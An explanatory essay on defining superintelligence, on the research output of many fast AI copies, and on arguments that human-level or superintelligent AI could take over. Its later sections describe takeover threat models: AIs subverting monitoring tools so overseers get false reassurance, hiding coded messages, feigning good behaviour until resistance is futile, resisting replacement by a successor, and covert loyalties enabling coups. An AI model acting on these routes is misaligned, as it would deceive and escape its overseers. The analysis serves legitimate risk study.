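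Nobody will ever run the contest that the chosen definition describes, so in practice people will have to judge by what real research fields have achieved. The Riemann hypothesis illustrates how difficult this is. Mathematicians failed to prove it for 167 years, which suggests that a large group might well have failed in ten years, but tens of thousands of them never worked on it at once. The successful attempt also involved a mathematician, and it solved only one problem, while the definition covers virtually all tasks.

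### Intelligence as a continuum

Genewein and colleagues say they don't need an exact boundary between AGI and superintelligence, because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They model it with the Legg–Hutter score, which is in effect a weighted average over all computable tasks. An agent that gets slightly better at one task raises its score slightly. If the shortest program that describes a puzzle is 20 bits long, going from complete failure to a perfect result on it adds only about a millionth of a point. The score doesn't jump when a system passes the median person or von Neumann, so any boundary is a convention.

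Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, is at the top of the continuum. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, giving simpler ones more weight. It revises these weights with each observation and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. By definition, no agent has a higher Legg–Hutter score, although a specialist can still beat AIXI at a particular task. AIXI is uncomputable, so programs can only approximate it. They get closer with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

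Real systems may improve unevenly even though the scale is smooth. The score also doesn't help decide where danger starts, because the skill that lets a system outwit its overseers may add almost nothing to an average over all computable tasks.

### One imagined system under every definition

Most of the definitions would exclude a single AI that worked at human speed and was 5% better than the best human expert at every mental task. No person has ever had such abilities, and any laboratory would want the system.

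| Definition | Whom or what the machine has to beat | Is the imagined AI superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains, by a lot | No |
| Bostrom's three forms, 2014 | Human speed, existing cognitive systems, or the limits of human ability | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Every individual human, by any margin | Yes |
| MIRI | Humans in all capacities, substantially | No |
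| Arbital | All humans in every domain, by a significant margin | No, only weakly superhuman |
| AI Futures Project | The best human, by twice the gap from best to median | No, but it is a TED-AI |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts over ten years | No |

If the best expert is 10 times as good as the median, the imagined AI has covered about 1% of the logarithmic distance from the best human to the AI Futures Project's ASI. Bostrom doesn't put a number on "much smarter", and someone could argue that a small edge in every field at once adds up to being much smarter. Genewein and colleagues come close to this view, since they would arguably call even a broad expert-level system a form of superintelligence, though one below their ASI.

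Only Yudkowsky and Soares's definition clearly includes the imagined von Neumann-level AI. Under that definition, the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would literally apply to a machine barely better than the best people. Some writers on AI safety find that implausible, and use "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system that could outthink humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares may not care much about the difference, since MIRI's introduction argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, and a system that meets the stricter definitions would then soon follow. If AI did stay near the level of the best scientists for ten years, people using different definitions would disagree throughout that time about whether superintelligence existed.

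### What a superintelligence could not do

Even a system that reached the highest threshold would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intelligence, beginning with physics. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person's would experience that delay as nearly 19 hours. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information, a maximum speed for computation and a maximum amount of information that a finite space with finite energy can hold.

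Nobody can simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment, and real experiments take time. If a drug trial has to follow patients for ten years, more intelligence will not finish it in one. Such trials are a problem for Genewein and colleagues' own threshold, which requires the machine to take a tenth of the time. The phrase "virtually all tasks" allows exceptions, but medicine alone could account for a great many. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to make.

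A superintelligence would also be ignorant of many things, because every measurement has finite precision and some facts are inaccessible. Arbital adds that people could not exploit this ignorance. It might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no person could say in advance whether its estimate was too high or too low.

Other limits come from mathematics. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Some solvable problems would take any computer impractically long in the worst case. But the worst case is often rare, and approximate solutions are often good enough.

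All these limits may be far above anything people can do. Arbital compares them to the heat of a supernova, which is finite but would still destroy anyone who walked into it in a flame-retardant suit. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

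## Whether many fast copies of a human-level AI add up to a superintelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a prisoner with an ordinary human mind who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. He called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and guessed that a machine capable of it would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for the machine. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speeding up a human-level mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

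Presumably it would not. A large population of fast von Neumann-level AGIs is a harder case, because human minds, given enough time, have produced all of science. No single copy would be smarter than the smartest people, but the population could do more work in a day than a large university does in a year.

### What software gains without being cleverer

Genewein and colleagues list advantages that AI systems have over people because they run on computers, and which grow as computers improve. None of these advantages requires a system to have thoughts that a person could not have. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. More hardware can let a system think faster, follow more lines of thought at once and hold far more in working memory. A system can also move to a better computer, and anyone with its files can copy it along with everything it has learned.

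A new human researcher needs about two decades of education. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) that a laboratory could teach one AI researcher the job and then copy it. Even at human speed, each copy would also put in about four times the hours of someone with a 40-hour job, because it could work all 168 hours of the week.

Identical AI systems could pool their learning directly, whereas human colleagues have to explain what they have learned to one another and lose much of it. Each system would compute how its own experience should change its internal parameters, and all of them would adopt the average change. Genewein and colleagues also cite a possible drawback from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence. He argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time, so a machine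 without that limit might not learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems at least some of these abstractions.

### The arithmetic of copies and speed

A company that could run one human-level AI could probably run a great many. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's computers could match about 7 million people on the tasks its models could already do. The models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, per day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by this measure the models would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens on software work that would fill a person's day, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing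 OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives a much lower figure of about 100,000.

For an AI to count as a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland require that a company be able to run 30 copies of it per human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as a human. A company with 300 human researchers would then have 9,000 agents doing the work of 270,000 researchers, 900 times the original staff.

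Aschenbrenner expected far more, about 100 million researcher-equivalents. He also wrote that a laboratory whose AI researchers run at about 5 times human speed could give up some efficiency to run fewer copies faster, with one million running at about 100 times human speed. Those million copies would do 100 million years of human work each year.

For the same total amount of work, speed is usually worth more than copies, because many jobs cannot be split. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) calls pure speed "serial labor acceleration". AI help amounts to a fourfold acceleration if a company would be equally happy to swap the AI for staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings. This is a much stronger claim than that staff produce four times as much. METR (2026) notes that AI may write longer code for the same purpose,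 and that some of its code would not otherwise have been written and is perhaps worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

### Diminishing returns to research labour

A laboratory with 900 times the labour will not progress 900 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same computers. A common model uses an exponent, λ:

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^λ

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour makes progress about 1.4 times as fast, and 900 times the labour makes it 30 times as fast.

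Kokotajlo and Lifland reached a similar figure with a different method. They started with informal surveys asking AI researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. Researchers who work 30 times faster on the same computers have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour they experience. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this would cut their progress per hour to 22% of normal, so the company would progress about 7 times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because the copies would share blind spots. This gave a speedup of 26 times, with a 90% range from 8 to 139, and they settled on 25.

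These inputs are weak. The poll on reduced computing power had six respondents, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the cut for blind spots as a wild guess. An earlier method multiplied separate speedups together and gave 417, which they set aside as too high. Still, in their estimates, running 30 times faster gives a factor of 7, compared with only 3 for having 30 times as many workers.

Other estimates differ widely. METR guessed that Anthropic's overall research pace would double when its researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, which implies a λ of 0.55. Aschenbrenner thought a million times the research effort would give at least 10 times the pace. If the gain were exactly 10 times, λ would be only 0.17.

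A fixed λ may also be the wrong model, because it lets progress grow without limit even if nobody adds computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two became strong complements, so that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computers. Weaker complementarity would still limit the pace of progress. If that pace were the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, which gives more weight to low values, unlimited labour could at most double it.

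| Assumption, with computing power for experiments fixed | Pace of progress with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|
| No diminishing returns (λ = 1) | 900× |
| 3.5 times the labour doubles the pace (λ = 0.55) | 43× |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 30× |
| A million times the labour gives 10 times the pace (λ = 0.17) | 3× |
| Harmonic mean of labour and computing power | 2× |
| Strict complements | 1× |

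Experience so far does not settle which row is right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But METR was studying a company moving at roughly twice its earlier pace, so a ceiling at 3 or 30 times that earlier pace would not show up yet.

Aschenbrenner reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories if extra labour is so valuable. Academics lack the laboratories' computers and unpublished results, which may explain much of the shortfall. AI copies inside a laboratory would have the results but would still have to share the computers.

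### A million von Neumanns against a research field

Under Genewein and colleagues' threshold, a superintelligence must outdo in one year what a group of experts could do in a decade. For 30,000 experts, that decade amounts to 300,000 years of work. A million von Neumann-level copies running at 100 times human speed would do that much work in about 26 hours. Over the full year, they would do about 333 times as much. If output is proportional to labour raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.5, they would produce about 18 times the experts' output. Each copy would also have the equivalent of a century to think, so the copies could follow far longer chains of thought than the experts could in their decade.

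So the copies easily supply enough labour. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems running orders of magnitude faster would be a superintelligence, and they argue this even for median-level AGI as they define it. The claim is harder to accept at that level, because it is unclear how much a century of study would help a mind that cannot do research. The argument is much stronger for von Neumann-level copies. Even so, the threshold for superintelligence depends on results, and more labour does not always produce them.

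Experiments are the most obvious obstacle. At 100 times human speed, a one-week experiment takes nearly two years of a copy's time. Aschenbrenner thinks the copies could use some of that time to find ways to avoid needing the experiment. An intern at a leading laboratory told him that a senior researcher had repeatedly predicted the results of the intern's proposed experiments without running them. Colleagues also agreed that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less computing power if researchers avoided bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. But these gains are limited, because more reviewers can't remove bugs from an experiment that has none, and the copies would still have to wait ten years for the results of a ten-year drug trial.

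Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of N advisers have a correlation r with one another, their average opinion is only as reliable as that of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r) independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are only as reliable as about ten independent advisers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial whether a team of language models has such a limit. The limit would matter most for questions of judgement, such as which line of research to fund. It would matter less for proofs, because a computer can confirm a correct proof even if only one copy finds it.

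The copies could specialise. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could train a specialist on many lifetimes of experience and then copy it as needed. A copy with the equivalent of thirty years' experience in virology would detect things that a copy trained in topology missed. In today's AI teams, though, the specialists often differ in little more than their prompts.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is the best evidence so far of what a large team of AI agents can do. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI encouraged separate groups to try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. The work used about 130 billion tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution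 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it cost "millions of dollars".

130 billion tokens equal between 65 and 2,200 years of one person's work at Epoch AI's conversion rates. That is less than 1% of the labour in Genewein and colleagues' threshold. Mathematicians may well have spent more time than that on the problem since 1934, so the amount of labour probably does not explain the success. OpenAI had just trained a much more capable model, and nearly 100 copies of it had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. The proof shows that 10,000 agents can work together productively, but it is weaker evidence that a larger number of agents can make up for less ability.

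Experiments on smaller teams are less encouraging. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams built from one model got better and then worse as they grew, while token use rose with the square of team size. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that adding agents made results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Earlier findings cited in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) suggest that teams help with work that splits into independent parts but can hurt when the steps depend on one another.

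These results limit the benefit of copies but don't make them a burden, since a laboratory can always use fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that better organisation can also raise the limit. The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents formed about 50 million pairs but sent only 2.7 million messages, so most pairs probably never exchanged a direct message. This spared the team much of the coordination work that grows with the square of its size.

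Some problems may need an idea that no amount of human-level thinking would reach. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on science from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and could not invent them. They call this possible limit an "abstraction barrier". If it exists, a million copies of that model would face it too. But von Neumann invented new concepts, so a system that could not do so would not be von Neumann-level.

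Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind also matters less for this threshold than it first appears, because the experts are human too, and a problem beyond all human thought would defeat them as well. The copies would lose only where the experts had something the copies lacked, such as ten years of experiments or a colleague who sees what every copy misses. The copies would very probably win in mathematics and software, but they might not in medicine and much of biology, and a system that fails there does not outperform the experts at "virtually all" tasks.

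### The dispute over the name

The online post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* treats a population like this as human-level. It describes a hypothetical "supercolony" of human minds that run on computers and run many fast copies of themselves. The minds share identical values, which might make them extraordinarily good at coordinating. The post concludes that even roughly human-level AI could kill everyone if it could take over its servers and run enough copies. A commenter objected that this was no longer human-level AI, because a system equal to all of humanity put together, with perfect coordination, "is literally a superintelligence".

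Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "human-level". The post applies the term to each mind, and the commenter applies it to everything an opponent would face. Both uses are consistent. Bostrom's terms describe the colony more precisely. It would be a speed superintelligence and, if it were large and well organised enough, a collective one. It would not be a quality superintelligence unless it discovered how to build one.

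The commenter also made the factual claim that human-level AI might not run fast. In the commenter's view, computers could stay for decades at human intelligence but a fiftieth of human speed, and somebody would probably spend a fortune to train a human-level system long before it could run at a decent pace. At that speed, a million copies would together do only 20,000 years of work in a calendar year, and each would get through about one week of thought. That is far short of the 300,000 years in Genewein and colleagues' threshold.

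Evidence from present systems is mixed on whether AI agents work faster than people. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents worked for the full 88 hours, each produced about 41 tokens a second, roughly five times Epoch AI's figure for human thought. But GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person for the same software work. An agent with the same output rate and that level of token use would finish tasks at between a seventh of human speed and 1.5 times human speed.

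A slow start might not last. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would make it 50 times cheaper in under three years. Cheaper computing immediately allows more copies, but it makes each copy faster only if engineers can spread its work across more chips.

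## The case that human-level AI is dangerous enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues that a large population of human-level AIs could be dangerous whether or not anyone calls it a superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he asks readers to picture a huge, fast-growing group of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that people on Earth would be right to worry, even if nobody in the group was smarter than a smart human. By "defeat", he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

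He likes this version of the argument because people get stuck on what "superintelligent" means and what such a system could do. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, quote his view that one can make "the entire case for being extremely concerned" while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. The AIs he has in mind are as capable as the most capable people, so they are von Neumann-level AGIs. The argument has five premises:

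1. Human-level AIs will soon be numerous.
2. Many of them will share goals, or at least act together.
3. Those goals may be misaligned.
4. The AIs will hold money, computer access and control over infrastructure.
5. A population with those numbers and resources could defeat or displace humanity without being cleverer than people.

In his essay, Karnofsky defends the claims about numbers, resources and who would win, but not the claim that the AIs will share misaligned goals. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then works out what would happen. Someone who expects misalignment to be rare could accept the whole essay and still not expect a takeover.

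### Numbers and resources

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the cost of training and running a human-level AI. Under its assumptions, whoever built the first one, around 2036, could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The forecast is old, and Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI was much lower, at the equivalent of about 7 million workers on tasks its models could already do.

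But the number of AIs could rise quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the models' efficiency about tenfold. At that rate, 7 million AIs would become more than 4 billion in two years. Even if growth were far slower, AIs would outnumber the world's fewer than 30 million active soldiers within a few years.

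Karnofsky expects people to hand over most of the resources to AIs voluntarily. Companies would use AIs throughout the economy because doing so was profitable, and might let them operate robots and weapons. If each AI could earn as much as a scientist or a trader, the AIs might end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He thinks a world with few AIs could be even more dangerous in many ways, because a single AI could copy itself with little competition for servers. This argument is less convincing, since such a world would also have fewer systems already under AI control.

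An AI that runs a company's accounts also doesn't own the money, and the company can cancel its access for as long as the company's controls work. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, is most worried about those controls. As he told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the tools people use to train, monitor and restrict AIs are themselves software. If the AIs subverted the computers that run these tools, people could keep getting reassuring reports long after they had lost control.

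### Dependence on people for power and chips

Human-level AIs would need electricity, chips and repairs, so people could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts in Cold Takes that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs would find a way around it. They could recruit human allies to hold property for them, or appear to do normal work on a company's servers while pursuing their own plans.

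Shulman thinks AIs would be most vulnerable early on, because giant server farms are few and easy to identify. He therefore expects an early takeover attempt to rely on secrecy. Patel asked him whether the Taliban and the Viet Cong had shown that better technology does not decide wars. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but could not easily suppress an insurgency within their legal and ethical limits. Data centres are fixed positions, so human-level AIs would be vulnerable in an open war soon after their arrival.

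An AI's dependence on people protects them better against extinction than against subjugation. An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a strong reason to keep some of them alive, but it could still subjugate them, since rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Shulman gives the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Locals with grievances against the empire made up the overwhelming majority of those who overthrew it, and the Spanish later subjugated them too.

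The Spanish also had better weapons, whereas human-level AIs would start with no better technology than everyone else. So the example supports the claim that a small force can win with local allies, but not that it can win without a technological lead. The AIs would have to make up for the lack of a lead with numbers, speed or access to systems that people had already given them.

### The objection that other AIs would outnumber the first one

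Running an AI costs much less than training it, so by the time a laboratory builds the first von Neumann-level AGI, billions of people may already be using slightly weaker AIs that can do most of the same work for a fraction of the price. A rogue system would then face all of those people and their AIs. A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, similarly argues that a single AI would have to be better than the vast majority of human and AI agents to gain control of the world. The commenter thinks this is extremely unlikely because specialists have an advantage in their own fields.

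How much outnumbering an opponent helps depends on the contest. A chess grandmaster can beat ten mediocre players at once because they play separate games and cannot combine their strength, but they would easily beat the grandmaster at tug-of-war. Computer security can resemble the chess match, since an attacker may need to find only one weakness that the defenders have missed.

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) gives more reasons why well-behaved AGIs might fail to protect people from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough. For example, a defensive AGI might want to search every private computer for copies of a rogue system, and few governments would allow it.

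Karnofsky instead replies that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if AIs in general had different goals from humans and were willing to work together. The billions of AI helpers would then side against humans. Shulman likewise told Patel that safety schemes that use one AI to police others fail if every AI would join a takeover when it saw the chance.

So the objection is strong if only one system is rogue, and Karnofsky's reply works only if misalignment is widespread. Suppose three companies ran equal numbers of AIs and only one company's AIs were misaligned. Two-thirds of the AI workforce, and nearly all of humanity, would be on the other side. Karnofsky finds such odds reassuring. He told Wiblin and Harris that the world already contains many evil people, and that law-abiding people keep them in check by outnumbering them.

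How much protection one AI model gives by watching another depends partly on how often different models have the same flaws. Copies of one model start with all the same flaws. Models from different companies may share many if the companies use similar data and training methods. If they do, buying a second company's model to watch the first would give less protection than it seems to.

### Whether the AIs would act together

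Even AIs with similar goals might fail to cooperate. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky guessed that many of the AIs' difficulties would come from coordinating with one another, especially across companies. But he still thought people would be in great trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

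In *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, the online writer yrimon distinguishes between purpose within a single conversation and purpose across all of a model's conversations. An AI helping someone plan a wedding pursues that user's goal. To conspire, copies of the model would also need a goal that stayed the same whoever was using them. Without one, they would be "weak willed geniuses", very able but easily led by whatever prompt they received, and their owners could use some copies to guard against others.

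Developers do not directly train models to have a common purpose, and yrimon sees no particular reason to expect one quickly. It becomes more likely when copies share a memory, keep learning while in use, delegate work to one another or train on long tasks. Some of this has already happened, as when OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents shared ideas. But OpenAI gave them their goal and organised their work, so their success is little evidence of whether copies would cooperate on a goal that nobody had given them.

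Conspirators also need to know whom they can trust. Many methods that would let AIs establish trust would also help their overseers. If AIs recruited one another by email, for instance, a human investigator could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Shulman is more pessimistic, because encrypted messages are hard to stop and AIs could leave references that people would not notice in ordinary documents.

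Copies of the same model might be able to coordinate without exchanging messages. Each could predict what another copy would do by working out what it would do in the same position. But this predictability also helps the owner, who can test a copy in a staged situation thousands of times. Shulman told Patel that a revolt looks "astonishingly difficult" from the AIs' point of view. Unlike human revolutionaries, they would have to plot while training constantly pushed them towards whatever answers human evaluators rate highly, and evaluators would give top ratings to evidence of a conspiracy.

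People could still be in danger if AIs failed to cooperate with one another. Rival groups of AIs could fight, and Shulman warned that the threat of mutual destruction might not restrain them. An AI might not care whether a particular copy of itself survived, as long as others did.

### One able agent with inhuman motives

In a comment on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, Byrnes claims that a single AGI could very plausibly kill everyone, even without copying or improving itself, if it had the abilities of an "ambitious intelligent charismatic methodical human" and radically nonhuman motives. He thinks history offers little reassurance, because hardly any human with those abilities has ever patiently tried to wipe out all of humanity. Such a person would also become more dangerous every year as biotechnology and other fields advance.

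Another commenter objected that many capable people have tried to wipe out part of humanity, but very few have succeeded. The reply was that the few successes justify pessimism more than the many failures justify optimism.

The danger from human-level AI depends partly on how many attempts to cause harm there will be. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But attempts by copies of the same model would not be independent, and defenders would learn from every failure they detected.

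The historical record is more relevant to a population of AIs than to Byrnes's single agent. The people who came closest to destroying whole groups usually controlled a state, with soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. A lone agent has to do the work itself or recruit people who don't understand what they are helping with. On the other hand, some threatened groups survived because outsiders defeated their attackers or took in refugees, and humanity has no outsiders to help it. But its eight billion members are spread across every continent, which makes it a much harder target than any past group.

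Another commenter pointed out that an AI would only have to damage society enough to stop people from interfering, which might not require killing everyone. Karnofsky also doubts that a takeover would mean extinction. He told Wiblin and Harris that AIs that had taken over might give up very little by letting people live comfortably on Earth, provided that people could not threaten them.

### Whether early systems would want power

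Humans evolved in conditions that rewarded planning to gain power over others. A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that the first AGIs' training may not reward such planning, so these AGIs might not seek power until they were much more intelligent. If so, human-level AIs could be numerous and well connected without being dangerous in the way Karnofsky fears.

Developers want AIs that can finish long projects alone, and money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any long project. Training for such projects could therefore teach an AI to seek these things even if no developer intended it. Some people will also make AIs dangerous on purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention "ChaosGPT", a deliberately misaligned system that people made shortly after GPT-4's release.

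In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which is some evidence that AI can overstep its limits before it is as reliable as a human employee. But a break-in is far less ambitious than a takeover, which would require sustained planning that could survive many setbacks.

In 2023, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. That estimate covers AIs of every capability level, and he attributed much of the danger to an intelligence explosion that would leave very little time for safety work. His estimate for human-level AIs alone would presumably be lower.

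### People who command an AI workforce

A population of AIs can be dangerous even if the AIs have no goals of their own, because whoever commands them can supply the goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators rely on supporters to run the state and suppress uprisings, and that those supporters can desert or overthrow them. If loyal AIs could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a dictator would need fewer human supporters. The AIs could also stay loyal indefinitely, while people change their minds and eventually die.

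Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he would work on AI full time even if he knew AIs would do exactly what people wanted, because the people in charge might have terrible values. Solving alignment would prevent a power grab by such people only if the resulting AIs refused to take part.

The researcher Tom Davidson describes three ways a small group could seize power with AI (Wiblin, 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group...*). Coup plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Secret loyalties could make any of these hard to detect. For example, an insider at an AI company might train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve the government that bought it.

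Some of these plans need more than human-level AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss power grabs in a world where AI has compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. A company that wanted to build an army from nothing would need enormous numbers of robots, while an elected leader would need only software to replace officials and analysts. The leader therefore seems the most plausible danger with human-level AI, and also the hardest to stop by switching off the servers, since the leader may control the agencies that would have to do it.

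An AI workforce could also help a small group develop weapons. Shulman told Patel that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed about 50,000 people and did not achieve much with the technology of its day. A secret programme of that size has to recruit thousands of experts, any of whom might refuse or talk. Loyal AIs could do much of the experts' thinking, although someone would still have to obtain materials and do the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that new weapons give reckless groups an advantage in blackmail, because a group that values human lives, including its own, cannot credibly threaten to destroy them.

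Here too, rivals with their own AI workforces would make a takeover harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and making sure that many parties have access to the best AI. But wide access would also give more people the means to misuse AI, so a government that feared new weapons more than a coup would want tight restrictions instead. A government could try to guard against both by giving many organisations access to the models but restricting the most dangerous abilities.

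Human and AI takeovers could also happen together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with a great deal and cannot easily use people to control it. If the AI were misaligned, the coup would already have removed most of the people who could have stopped it.

### Defences and warning signs

If these arguments are right, serious danger could begin before any intelligence explosion. It could come from a laboratory's own models, a criminal group or an elected government, so security at one leading company would not be enough. But the AIs would be no cleverer than the people guarding against them, though perhaps much faster, so human institutions would have a reasonable chance of containing the danger.

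Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people should try to make takeover extremely hard, or basically impossible, while AIs are still at roughly human level. Many of the measures are familiar from other kinds of security and don't require anyone to understand an AI far smarter than humans. A company can run its monitoring on separate computers that its AIs can't reach, and limit how much memory copies of an AI share. A government can require human approval for the use of force, and let independent inspectors check military AI for secret loyalties.

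Institutions may still act too late if nothing appears to be wrong. Karnofsky thinks a misaligned AI might do best by staying helpful and honest until people had gradually put it in charge of so much that it no longer had to fight for control. A good record would then be weak evidence of safety, because a well-behaved AI and a patient, hostile one would have the same record.

However, an AI that waits could lose its chance to act if its developer plans to replace it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* suggests that an AI facing deletion might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about models that know their developers will replace them within months. Human-level AIs would be especially likely to fail in such attempts, so the first attempts might give people a useful warning.

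In *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, yrimon imagines a model that tries to persuade all its users to lobby politicians against the release of its successor. This would be a "fire alarm", because it would show that the current AI saw the next one as a threat. A commenter thought this scenario unlikely, since an AI trained to help with one task at a time might help build its successor without worrying whether they shared the same goals.

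In Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could rely on them to stop a takeover in time. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to join forces and win.

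## The case that the main danger begins with superintelligence

Some of the people most worried about AI think the main danger comes from superintelligence rather than human-level systems. MIRI argues that an AI that resists interference may be only a nuisance while it is less intelligent than people, but becomes an enormous problem once it is smarter. The civil war that Karnofsky fears would be between near equals, whereas MIRI expects a conflict with a superintelligence to be as one-sided as a chess game between a person and Stockfish.

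The argument took shape in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Soares put its conclusion in the title of their 2025 book. Their colleagues at MIRI wrote the institute's introduction independently of the book, and both men reviewed it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human ability is not a ceiling for AI.
2. A superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage through technology and strategy that people cannot foresee.
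3. Its goals would not reliably be the ones its developers intended.
4. It could behave well until resistance was futile.
5. People therefore could not correct the first serious failure.

An AI at any level of capability can have the wrong goals, but the rest of the argument depends on the system being well beyond the human range. So does the main reason for thinking people would not notice the wrong goals in time.

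### Room above human ability

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and became far better than any human player in three days. MIRI expects something similar in science, partly for physical reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The human birth canal limited the evolution of larger brains, but a company that wants ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. Bensinger argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that one large advantage, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough to take a system past human level.

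Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, also guesses that there is a lot of room above human level, but she doubts that this is true of every important skill. For example, superhuman prosecutors might face superhuman defence lawyers, and customers might learn to resist much better advertising.

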